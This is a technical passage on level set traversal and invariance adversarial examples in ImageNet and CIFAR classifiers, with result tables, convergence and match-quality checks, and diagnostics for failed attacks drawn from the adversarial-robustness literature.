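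Computing and storing the Jacobian J takes the most time and memory. For an ImageNet classifier, J takes up about 600 megabytes per image in 32-bit numbers and requires 1,000 backward passes instead of one. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran 400 steps on a batch of 100 images in 101.8 seconds, or about one second per image. At the same speed, 1,000 backward passes at each of 400 steps would take about 17 minutes per image, not counting the matrix algebra. An iterative solver can avoid storing J, but the number of passes it needs depends on how unevenly the outputs respond to changes in different directions.

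*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) finds the same directions another way, using the pullback metric, a matrix that measures how far a small change to the input moves the output. Its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the directions that leave the whole output unchanged to first order. The matrix has a row and a column for every input value, so for an ImageNet photograph it would have about 22.7 billion entries, compared with one million for JJᵀ.

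An approximate projection might need much less computation. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports the singular values of the Jacobian for several image encoders, which measure how strongly an encoder's output responds to independent directions in the input. For CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, the values fall rapidly, so a few directions account for most of the response. Removing only those directions from Δ should hold most of the output steady. For Barlow Twins, the values stay nearly level, so this shortcut would not work. These encoders return feature vectors, not class scores, and a classifier's logits may behave differently.

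Holding one class's confidence at a high value also limits the confidences of the other classes. In their slides on the method, *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues give the confidence of their goose photograph as 0.997. The other 999 classes share the remaining 0.003, so any image with at least the same goose confidence matches all 1,000 confidences to within 0.003, though its logits may be very different.

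### Results on four ImageNet classifiers

Balasubramanian and colleagues took about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as reference images and paired each with five random destination images from other classes. They tested standard and adversarially trained versions of two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S. The adversarial training used changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. For all four networks, they set η to 0.01, ε to 0.002, δ to 0.2 and m to 400.

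They used four measures of how closely the result resembled the destination image:

- **RMSE** is the root mean square difference over all pixel values.
- **Largest difference** is the greatest change to any one pixel value, the L∞ norm.
- **SSIM** compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and equals 1 for identical images.
- **LPIPS** compares the activations that the two images produce in another network, here AlexNet, and is designed to follow human judgements of similarity. It equals 0 for identical images.

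| Network | RMSE | Largest difference | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

For both standard networks, the results are close to the destination image on every measure. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the largest difference is high but the RMSE is low, so only a few pixel values can differ that much. In an image with these average values, at most about 230 of the 150,528 pixel values could differ by 0.746. Balasubramanian and colleagues sometimes saw faint traces of the reference image in these results. The traces are more visible for the adversarially trained DeiT-S, but the images still look much more like the destination.

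They then measured path confidence, which is the average confidence in the reference image's class along the straight line from the reference image to the result. Every point on this line is a blend of the two images, so the midpoint between a goose and a dog looks like a double exposure.

Triangle confidence extends this to two dimensions. It is the average confidence over blends of the reference image and two of its five results. Five results give ten triangles per reference image, and Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled 66 evenly spaced blends from each. They also report the share of these blends whose confidence is at least the reference image's confidence minus a given amount.

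| Network | Reference confidence | Path confidence | Triangle confidence | Share of triangle at most 0.1 below reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 79% |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 43% |

The path confidence is high for all four networks relative to the reference image's confidence. For two networks it is higher than the reference confidence, which shows how much the correction raises confidence. A random classifier would average a confidence of 0.001.

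The triangle figures probably make the high-confidence regions look more solid than they are. A regular grid of 66 points has 11 points on each side, so 21 of them lie on the two sides that start at the reference image, where the confidence is already known to be high. If Balasubramanian and colleagues used such a grid, the other 45 points average about 0.37 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.78 for the adversarially trained one. The standard network's superlevel set therefore looks more like a star than a solid region, with narrow arms reaching towards images of other classes.

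Balasubramanian and colleagues call this structure "star-like". A set is star-like if it contains a point from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside it. They tested only lines to images their algorithm had found, so the result describes only part of the superlevel set.

They found similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 reference images and a destination image from each of the nine other classes. A standard WideResNet had a path confidence of 0.985 and a triangle confidence of 0.857. Three adversarially trained models had triangle confidences between 0.785 and 0.888. Their confidence on the reference images was lower, between 0.629 and 0.745.

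### How the number of steps affects the distances

Each sideways step removes 1% of the remaining difference between the two images, except for the component along the gradient. If that component is small, 0.99ᵐ of the original difference should remain after m steps, for any network. Tests of the standard ResNet-50 on 500 images closely match this prediction.

| Steps | Predicted remainder | RMSE | Largest difference | Path confidence | Triangle confidence |
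|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.141 | 0.351 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 0.052 | 0.133 | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.985 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 1.8% | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.960 | 0.56 |

With an initial RMSE of about 0.385, the formula matches the first three rows almost exactly and predicts 0.007 for the fourth. The RMSE of 0.008 therefore mainly reflects when the search stopped, rather than how close the image can get with the confidence held fixed. With η at 0.05, the formula predicts an RMSE of almost zero after 400 steps. The measured RMSE was 0.004 and the largest difference was 0.040, so these values are better estimates of the change needed to keep the confidence.

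The triangle confidence also falls as the results approach their destinations, so a network whose results stay further away has an advantage on this measure. This doesn't seem to explain the high value for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its RMSE of 0.029 is between those in the second and third rows, where the standard network's triangle confidence is 0.70 and 0.61, but its triangle confidence is 0.83. This supports Balasubramanian and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training made this ResNet-50 ignore more changes. They found the trend less clear for DeiT-S because adversarial training lowered the confidence in the reference images so much.

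### Is the result just an ordinary adversarial example?

The images found for the standard ResNet-50 are so close to their destination images that they are also sensitivity adversarial examples of those destination images. A standard targeted attack that starts from the dog photograph can produce such an image without searching from the goose.

In the two-pixel example, the traversal starts at (0, 0) and approaches (0, 4). That point is also the closest image to the destination (3, 4), in L2 distance, that has the same output as the reference image. For any linear classifier, an exact traversal and a minimal attack on the destination lead to the same image.

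Balasubramanian and colleagues reply that a straight, high-confidence path joins their images to the reference image, and that ordinary adversarial examples lack such a path. They tested this on 1,000 pairs of images with a standard ResNet-50, using both a targeted attack and the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues. For both attacks, the network's confidence was high at each end of the straight line between the images, but the median confidence dropped to nearly zero in between. On the lines to their own images, the median stayed close to 1.

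In a linear classifier, this path would be uninformative because every level set is flat, so a straight path within the set connects any two of its points. In a deep network, the path is evidence about the shape of the region. Balasubramanian and colleagues offer a partial explanation for ReLU networks. If a line crosses n linear regions, each region contributes one gradient, so there are typically at least 150,528 − n independent directions at right angles to all of them. This allows for straight paths, but it doesn't explain why one of them should lead almost exactly to an arbitrary photograph of a dog.

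The reply is convincing only if the path is straight, because bent paths are common. Fawzi and colleagues used the CaffeNet classifier to look for paths between ordinary ImageNet photographs and adversarial examples with the same predicted class. Whenever the midpoint of a line had the wrong label, they moved it back into the region with the right label and did the same for both halves. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs they tried.

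Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, also found bent paths, and measured how far confidence falls along straight ones. They recorded a GoogLeNet classifier's highest cross-entropy loss on the straight line between the two images in each of 5,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs of the same class, and in 5,000 pairs where one image was an adversarial example. The median was 1.79 for the ordinary pairs and 5.99 for the adversarial ones, or confidences of about 17% and 0.25%. They conjecture that even in randomly initialised networks, almost any two inputs with the same prediction are connected by a path that keeps that prediction. If so, a bent path between a goose and a dog is little evidence of what a network has learned.

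Level Set Traversal therefore finds unusual adversarial examples, for which confidence stays higher along the straight line to the reference image than it does with ordinary attacks. However, the published figures are averages and medians, which can hide a short drop in confidence or a few failed pairs. Reporting the minimum confidence on each line would be a stricter test. The comparison attacks also tried only to change the prediction at the end of the line. The comparison didn't include an attack that started from the dog and raised the confidence at several points along the line, which might find equally good paths.

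The path also doesn't show that a standard network has lost the information that separates a dog from a goose. The network classifies the dog photograph correctly, and the difference between that photograph and the result is tiny. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that extending the line even slightly beyond the result quickly lowers the goose confidence. This suggests that the region of high goose confidence has a very thin arm ending next to the dog photograph, rather than covering photographs of dogs.

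The objection is weaker for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the largest difference averages nearly 50 times the 4/255 used in its training, yet its results look much like the destination. The network ignores changes from goose to dog that are far larger than those it was trained to ignore.

Straight paths may also matter for detecting attacks. Vrabel and colleagues built a detector that uses the loss along the line between a test image and a fixed photograph of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it detected the Carlini–Wagner attack with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the best of five other detectors. An attacker could use that photograph as the reference image for Level Set Traversal. Confidence would then be high along the whole line, and the detector would lose the signal it mainly relies on, though neither group tested this.

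Training a network to remove these arms would be hard. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that if a region had an arm towards only one other class, extra training on that pair of classes might remove it, but they found arms towards every class they tried. Adding the images to training would also require a lot of computation, because each one takes 200 to 400 steps to produce. After only 10 steps, the image is still visibly different from the destination.

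### Work on similar regions in 2025 and 2026

More recent research has mostly studied predicted classes or internal representations rather than the confidence in one class. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, asked whether the region of images with the same predicted class has holes. A path between two images can't show whether there are holes, since a ring has a hole but still contains a path between any two of its points.

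They took four images with the same predicted class, joined them in a loop with paths inside the region, and tried to cover the loop with a surface that also stayed inside. Their algorithm divides the surface into patches and checks the predicted class at sample points. If a patch fails, the algorithm splits it into four and moves any new corner with the wrong class back into the region. It accepts a patch without further checks once the corners have the right class and differ from each other by at most half a grey level per pixel on average.

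All 6,000 loops passed, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. To check that the method can fail, Swaminathan and Akgün ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill the loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less.

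When Swaminathan and Akgün checked 8,450 points on two of the surfaces more closely, six had the wrong class. On CIFAR-100, all 2,000 loops in trained networks passed, compared with 877 of 1,520 in randomly initialised networks, whose logits they had adjusted so that the predictions covered more than one class.

If these regions have no holes, any path between two images can gradually change into any other without changing the prediction. The bent paths of Fawzi and colleagues and the straight ones of Balasubramanian and colleagues would then be different routes through one connected region. But the four corner images were ordinary images that the network had assigned to the class, not dogs altered to be classified as geese. Confidence can also vary widely across a surface where the prediction stays the same.

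*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients, which Level Set Traversal can't do. It holds the response of one output unit fixed, such as the one for "cup", while changing the image as much as possible in its pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer. This approach could work on classifiers with random or non-differentiable parts, while Balasubramanian and colleagues say Level Set Traversal would need changes to handle them. The search has no destination image, so the researcher doesn't decide what the result will look like. In vision transformers, changing the pixels mainly altered properties such as brightness and gave images that were hard to interpret.

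In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) treat it as known that unrelated images can have the same representation in a vision transformer. Their own analysis found that imperceptible changes to an image can also produce large changes in its representation, particularly in the later layers.

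## Checking that the search has converged

A gradient search ends when it meets a stopping rule or runs out of steps, and neither guarantees a match. Three separate questions need an answer before the image is worth showing to people:

- Has the loss stopped falling?
- Is the residual small enough?
- Does the finished image still match outside the optimiser, for example after rounding to 8-bit pixel values?

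Convergence and a match to the target need separate checks. With pixel values limited to between 0 and 1, the three-pixel search for the logits (2.5, 1) stops permanently at (1, 0, 1), with a residual of (−0.5, 0). Its loss has converged, but the image doesn't produce the target logits. After three steps, the unrestricted search for (2, 1) has a residual of length 0.28 that still halves at every step, so a tolerance of 0.3 would accept the image before the search has converged.

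### Has the loss stopped falling?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting an attack's success rate against the number of iterations until the curve levels off. Another check is to double the iterations and see whether the results improve. For a matching search, plotting the loss on a logarithmic axis makes more sense. If the loss starts at 100 and halves every 100 steps, it is below 1 after 700 steps and looks flat on an ordinary axis, but a logarithmic axis shows a straight line that is still falling.

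Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automate the check. At each step, they record the lowest loss so far. They then divide the fall in this number over the last 10 steps by the difference between the highest and lowest values in the whole run. If the result is 1% or more, they count the search as incomplete.

That threshold is too lenient for matching. The search that halves its loss every 100 steps would count as converged after about 300 steps, when its loss is still about 12. A safer test divides the recent fall in loss by the current loss. In this example, that ratio is about 7% for every ten steps, however long the search runs.

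A loss curve can also level off because the steps have become too small. Many searches shrink the step size on a fixed schedule, which flattens the loss whether or not a better image is nearby. A simple way to check for a better image is to restart from the final image with the original step size.

A more direct check uses the gradient g. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the loss can fall, to first order, by at most the sum of gᵢxᵢ over pixel values with a positive gradient plus the sum of |gᵢ|(1 − xᵢ) over those with a negative one. At (0, 0, 0), with the target (2, 1), the gradient is (−2, −1, −3) and the total is 6. At (1, 0, 1), with the target (2.5, 1), the gradient is (−0.5, 0, −0.5). Both pixel values with a negative gradient are already at 1, so the total is 0.

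A sum of zero proves that no valid image has a lower loss when the classifier is linear, but for a deep network it shows only that no small change helps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing toolkit, describes how Li and colleagues used a related quantity, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), to diagnose gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. They found the problem in some models trained with TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training.

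*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) examined gradient attacks on standard and adversarially trained models from start to finish, including the loss curve and the number of steps before the classifier failed. These records described the attacks' progress well but could mislead when read on their own. Similarly, you can't tell from a flat loss curve how closely the image's output matches the target.

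### Seven measures of the match

Let t be the target logits, z the logits obtained, r = z − t the residual, and K the number of classes. Let q and p be the confidences corresponding to t and z. The same measures, except KL divergence, apply to hidden activations.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | (1/K) Σ rₖ² | Large errors on a few classes |
| Largest single-logit error | max \|rₖ\| | How many other logits are wrong |
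| KL divergence | Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ) | Errors on classes with low confidence |
| Relative residual | ‖r‖ / ‖t‖ | Which classes have the errors |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(zₖ − z̄)(tₖ − t̄) / √[Σ(zₖ − z̄)² Σ(tₖ − t̄)²] | A change of scale, or a constant added to every logit |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | Any change that keeps the order |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels | 10 log₁₀(Σtₖ² / Σrₖ²) | The same as the relative residual |

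With 1,000 classes, an error of 1 on a single logit gives a mean squared error of only 0.001. KL divergence, like any comparison based on confidences, can be small even when some logits are far from their targets. For the earlier target (10, 0, −5) and result (10, −5, 0), it is about 0.0002, although two logits are wrong by 5. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it, which is an advantage if only the confidences have to match.

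A constant added to every logit can make the relative residual misleadingly small. If the target logits are (2, 1) and the result is (2.5, 0.5), the relative residual is 32%. Adding 100 to every logit in both vectors leaves the confidences unchanged but reduces the relative residual to 0.5%. Subtracting each vector's average logit from its entries before computing the residual avoids this.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the relative residual on a logarithmic scale. A relative residual of 10% is 20 decibels and one of 1% is 40 decibels, so reporting both adds no information. The percentages that Sabour and colleagues gave for feature adversaries are not comparable with either measure, because Sabour and colleagues divided by the distance at the start of the search. Engstrom and colleagues divided by the norm of the target features, as in the table.

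Spearman correlation is a poor way to check whether the predicted class matches. If two sets of 1,000 logits have the same order except that the top two are swapped, the predicted class differs, but the correlation is still 0.99999999.

### The same error in two places

Suppose the target logits for a ten-class classifier are (8.0, 7.6, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4). A search matches all of them exactly except the top two, where the errors are −0.3 and +0.3. Those logits become 7.7 and 7.9, so the predicted class changes. The mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.09)/10 = 0.018.

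Another search ends with the same mean squared error, but spread evenly across the ten logits, so each is off by √0.018, or about 0.134. Even if the top logit is too low and the second too high, they become 7.866 and 7.734, and the prediction stays the same. The table assumes the ten errors alternate in sign.

| Measure | Error on the top two logits | Error spread over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.018 | 0.018 |
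| Relative residual | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 29.6 dB | 29.6 dB |
| Pearson correlation | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.988 | 1 |
| Largest single-logit error | 0.300 | 0.134 |
| KL divergence | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Predicted class | changes | stays the same |

Only the last three measures distinguish the two results. One of them, Spearman correlation, is much more sensitive to a single swap in the ranking with ten classes than it would be with 1,000.

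### A residual that cannot change the prediction

Let a be the class with the highest target logit, b any other class, and g the gap between the highest and second-highest target logits. The prediction can change from a to b only if

r_b − r_a ≥ t_a − t_b ≥ g.

The left side is the dot product of r with a vector that has −1 in position a, +1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the dot product is at most √2 ‖r‖. The prediction therefore can't change if

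‖r‖ < g/√2.

In the example, g is 0.4 and the bound is 0.283. Both residuals have a norm of 0.424, so the bound can't guarantee that either is harmless, although one is. A looser bound on the norm would not be safe, because errors of −0.2 and +0.2 on the top two logits have a norm of exactly 0.283 and produce a tie. It is also enough for every logit's error to be smaller than g/2 in size, because the errors on any two logits can then close the gap between them by less than g. The evenly spread error passes this test, because its error on each logit is 0.134 and g/2 is 0.2.

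The bound on the mean squared error is g²/(2K). For a gap of 0.4, this is 0.008 with ten classes and 0.00008 with 1,000. A single tolerance for all images therefore makes little sense. The goose photograph in the previous section had a confidence of 0.997, so its top logit was at least 5.8 above the next, and any residual with a norm below 4.1 would leave the prediction unchanged.

That bound guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same. Claiming that all the logits match requires a much stricter tolerance.

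If the search matched features instead, the last layer's weights convert the mismatch into logits. A feature error Δh changes the gap between classes a and b by (W_a − W_b)·Δh, where W_a and W_b are the rows of the weight matrix for those classes. The prediction is safe if, for every other class b,

‖Δh‖ < (t_a − t_b) / ‖W_a − W_b‖.

The class that sets the limit may not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower logit can be easier to reach if its weights differ more from those of class a.

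### How Feather and colleagues made and checked metamers

Another way to choose a tolerance is to compare the match with the similarity of unrelated images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this for images and sounds that they later showed to human participants. For the images, they took 400 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories and tried to reproduce each photograph's activations at a chosen layer:

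1. Start from noise, with pixel values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05.
2. Compute the normalised distance ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A holds the photograph's activations and A′ those of the current image.
3. Move the image down the gradient of this distance, by at most η in L2 norm.
4. Repeat for 24,000 steps. Start with η = 1 and halve it after every 3,000 steps.

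The text calls the loss a squared error, although the printed formula has no square. Both versions have their minimum at an exact match.

The schedule gives the image plenty of room to move, since the step limits add up to about 5,977 and no two valid images of 224 by 224 pixels are more than 388 apart. But in the last 3,000 steps, η is 1/128 and the image can move by at most 23.4 in total. The loss curve could flatten just because the steps are small, so a flat curve would be weak evidence of convergence without a check on the match itself.

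When Feather and colleagues matched activations just after a ReLU, neurons that were off contributed no gradient. They solved this by treating the derivative of that ReLU as 1 everywhere. They left the derivatives of earlier ReLUs unchanged.

An image had to meet two conditions before Feather and colleagues used it in an experiment.

The match had to be better than chance. They computed the Spearman correlation, the squared Pearson correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio between the two sets of activations, then did the same for 1,000,000 random pairs from the training data. On all three measures, the value for the generated image had to fall outside the distribution for the random pairs. For HMAX, an older model of the visual system, they used only the signal-to-noise ratio.

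The network had to predict the same one of the 16 categories for the generated image and the photograph. For networks without a classifier, the researchers trained one on top.

The three match measures complement each other. If every activation is half its target value, both correlations are 1, but the signal-to-noise ratio is only 6 decibels. If every activation has the wrong sign, the squared Pearson correlation is still 1, while the signal-to-noise ratio is −6 decibels. Spearman correlation gives small and large activations equal weight, whereas large activations dominate the other two measures.

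The random pairs set a meaningful minimum. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so about 1,000 of the million pairs should show the same class, and the generated image has to match better than those too. But an image can beat every random pair and still leave a large residual. If the best pair had a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, an image with 9 would pass with a relative residual of 35%. Feather and colleagues report that the matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1. The remaining variation in match quality didn't predict how well people recognised the images, so poor convergence doesn't explain the low recognition of images made from late layers.

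The class condition is weaker than it looks. Each image's category came from the most confident of the 231 ImageNet classes that belong to the 16 categories, and the other 769 classes were ignored. Two images could therefore both pass as "dog" even if the network assigned them to different breeds. In practice the class condition mattered little, because very few images that met the match condition failed it.

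When Feather and colleagues added a strong smoothness penalty to the loss, only 2 of 400 images met the match condition at the first ReLU layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Weaker penalties gave usable images, but the activations still tended to match less well than without a penalty.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* uses the same normalised distance to search across several networks. The search takes ten steps on one network before moving to the next, for 40,000 steps in total, while the learning rate falls from 1.0 to 0.005. The printed algorithm returns only the loss from the last step, which could be low for that step's network even if the image matches poorly on the others. To judge the results, the paper compares predicted classes and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, to compare distributions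 of distances between activations. The divergence describes a whole batch of images, so it can't confirm that any one of them matches its reference.

### Testing the finished image

Optimisers work with 32-bit numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, rounding to the nearest level changes a value by at most 1/510, or about 0.002. If a logit's derivatives with respect to the pixel values all have magnitude 0.001, rounding a 224 by 224 colour image could change that logit by up to 0.3. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the derivatives, the typical change is only about 0.0004, because their effects mostly cancel.

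Rounding errors can be closely related to the derivatives when a search barely changes its starting image. If the search starts from an 8-bit photograph and changes no value by more than 0.0015, rounding restores the original photograph and removes the match. Rozsa and colleagues avoided this problem in LOTS by testing a rounded copy at every step.

The reliable test is to save the image in a lossless format, load it in a separate program, and recompute the residual with the classifier set up as it would be in use. This is the residual to report. JPEG is unsuitable because its compression changes the pixel values.

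The classifier can also behave differently during the search and the test. Batch normalisation layers rescale activations using their mean and variance. During training, they compute these from the current batch of images, but in normal use they rely on stored values. If the layers stay in training mode during a search, an image's logits depend on the other images in the batch, and the match may disappear when the image is tested alone.

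*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports this mistake in the published evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack left the classifier with 60.15% accuracy. Freezing the batch normalisation and running 75 steps instead of 20 reduced accuracy to 1% or less.

The search sometimes uses a simplified classifier because the real one contains a step with no useful derivative. Pintor and colleagues describe a defence that compresses every image as a JPEG before classifying it. The defence's inventors attacked the classifier without the compression, and most of the resulting images failed to fool the full system. Likewise, an image that produces the chosen pattern on a simplified classifier is only a candidate until it does so on the real one.

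Some failures come from returning the wrong image. Pintor and colleagues found that the standard gradient attack in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of the run, even when it had failed and an earlier one had succeeded. A matching search can lose its best image in the same way, especially if its steps are large or its gradients are noisy. It should keep a copy of the image with the smallest residual after rounding.

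### Stuck or unreachable

If the residual stays large, there may be no image with the target outputs, or the search may have failed to find one. The last layer's shape can make an invented pattern unreachable, and for logits we can compute part of the unavoidable residual in advance. If the search ends with a residual of about that size, further optimisation probably won't reduce it much.

In other cases, the most useful test is to give the search a target that an image certainly produces. It can start with the easiest version:

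1. Start at the reference image itself. The residual should be zero, and if it isn't, the code prepares the two images differently.
2. Start at the reference image plus a little noise, then increase the noise. If the search succeeds from nearby but not from further away, the optimiser is getting stuck.
3. Start at the intended starting image and use the outputs of several real photographs as targets. If it reaches these but never the invented pattern, the pattern is probably at fault.

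When the search has a perturbation bound, the reference image is usually outside it, so a matching image may not exist within the bound. A researcher can still test the search on a reachable target by choosing an image inside the bound, recording its logits, and running the search from the starting image to match them. Adding random noise to the starting image gives an easy test, because the noise hardly changes the logits. An image that an ordinary attack has already pushed towards another class gives a harder and more informative test.

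Relaxing the bound is a similar check. On the adversarially trained network of Engstrom and colleagues, the match improved as the bound grew. A broken optimiser is therefore unlikely to explain the poor matches under tight bounds, though the search may still have missed better ones.

Restarts from different images or random noise also help. If they end with very different residuals, the worse ones were stuck. If they all end with the same residual, the cause is more likely to be the target or the pixel limits. Failures alone are weak evidence that the target can't be reached, because twenty failed restarts are still consistent, at the 95% level, with a search that succeeds about once in seven attempts.

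### Checking the gradient and the loss

A search can't be trusted if its gradients are wrong. One check compares the gradient with the measured slope of the loss L. For a direction v of length 1 and a small distance η, the two sides of

v·∇L(x) ≈ [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / (2η)

should agree. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtering images, reports this test on an ImageNet vision transformer, with ten random directions per image and values of η from 0.01 to 0.0001. The gradients had a median norm of 1.67, and the mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01.

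A mismatch of that size is small only if the slope is much larger. In an image with 150,528 values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a gradient of norm 1.67 gives a typical slope of about 0.004. An absolute mismatch of 0.004 would then be as large as the slope. Dividing the mismatch by the slope, or choosing v along the gradient, makes the test much more informative.

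Pintor and colleagues also check whether the gradients are zero, whether computing them returns an error, and whether the loss varies sharply near the image. For the last check, they evaluate the loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image. If it differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average, they treat the gradients as unreliable and average them over noisy copies of the image.

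Even if the gradients are sound, the loss may be wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if even a perfect optimiser could minimise it without achieving the attack's goal. Cosine distance is inconsistent for matching logits because it can be zero when the two logit vectors differ in scale. Squared logit error is consistent, but adding a smoothness penalty generally makes the loss inconsistent.

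No loss works best on every network. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, with two losses on defended classifiers. One classifier used defensive distillation, a training method that produces extreme confidences. Its accuracy was 99% when the attack used cross-entropy and 0% when it used a loss based on differences between logits. Another classifier used a defence meant to detect manipulated images, and its accuracy was 3% under cross-entropy and 68% under the logit-difference loss.

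Changing the optimiser can also help. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that attacks using only the classifier's outputs sometimes work where gradients are hard to use. Comparisons between optimisers need care. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) identify unverified code and unequal computing budgets as causes of misleading results. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions.

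### How well published tests detect failed attacks

Pintor and colleagues combined their checks into six indicators and applied them to seven defences, most of which were already known to have flawed evaluations. They then fixed the problems they found in each attack. The table gives the share of 100 test images that the classifier still got right, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

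| Defence | Main problems found | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unusable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy loss, successful images discarded | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Noisy loss, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector (*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*) | Very small gradients, too few steps | 77% | 1% |
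| JPEG compression | Attack on a simplified classifier | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Too few steps, search trapped in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

(For JPEG compression, the paper's text gives 0.01% after the repair, but its table gives 0.01 as a fraction, and 0.01% is impossible with 100 images.)

Pintor and colleagues included attacks on a standard network and an adversarially trained one as examples of sound evaluations, and these attacks triggered no indicators. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all, the defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, still triggered the indicators. This warning was probably right, because the repair averaged gradients over 2,000 noisy copies, a tenth as many as in the more successful attack by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues.

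One check is to run the search on a target that certainly exists. If the perturbation is unbounded, some allowed image must change the model's prediction, because the allowed images include images from every other class. Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on six models with published robustness claims, using ten images for each. The attack failed on at least two images for every model, and on all ten for one of them. An optimiser can therefore get stuck even when it can change the image freely, so a large residual from an unbounded matching search doesn't prove that the target is unreachable.

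Zimmermann and colleagues go further by modifying the classifier so that a solution exists within the perturbation bound. They sample images around an ordinary image, some well inside the bound and some exactly on it. They then keep every layer except the last and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Each sampled image on the boundary now has a different class from the original image, so it is a solution that an attack could find.

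An attack passes if it succeeds for at least 95% of the images. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. The attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence originally succeeded for 4% of the images, and for 100% after the repair.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but its users had set it to move images away from the predicted class instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, the planted solutions were too easy to find, and random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time.

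For this reason, Zimmermann and colleagues always compare an attack with random sampling that uses about the same number of classifier evaluations. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random sampling then succeeds about as often, passing the test is little evidence that the attack searches well. Testing a matching search on a planted target requires the same comparison, since random changes to the starting image may produce logits close to the planted ones.

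Four of the stronger attacks that broke their defences also failed the test. An attack that fails the test can therefore still be useful, but if it finds no image, that is poor evidence that none exists. For a matching search, the evidence is stronger if a search with the same code, settings and starting image reaches difficult planted targets but not the real one. This still isn't proof, because the real target may be harder to reach than the planted ones.

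## Checking that people see a different class

A matching image can have a tiny residual and still look just like the reference image. The search compares only outputs, so researchers have to check separately what people see. Several of the searches described so far relied on the researchers' own impressions. Feather and colleagues always looked at sample images before running an experiment. This revealed the largest effects, but they couldn't predict the experiment's results with certainty.

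People looking at a matching image may see the reference class, another valid class, or nothing they can name. The table shows what each outcome counts as, assuming the classifier's outputs match.

| What people see | Invariance adversarial example, 2018 definition | Invariance adversarial example, bounded definition | Recognition test for metamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference class | No | No | Pass |
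| Another valid class | Yes | Yes, if the change is within the bound | Fail |
| Nothing they can name | Undecided | No | Fail, apart from lucky guesses |

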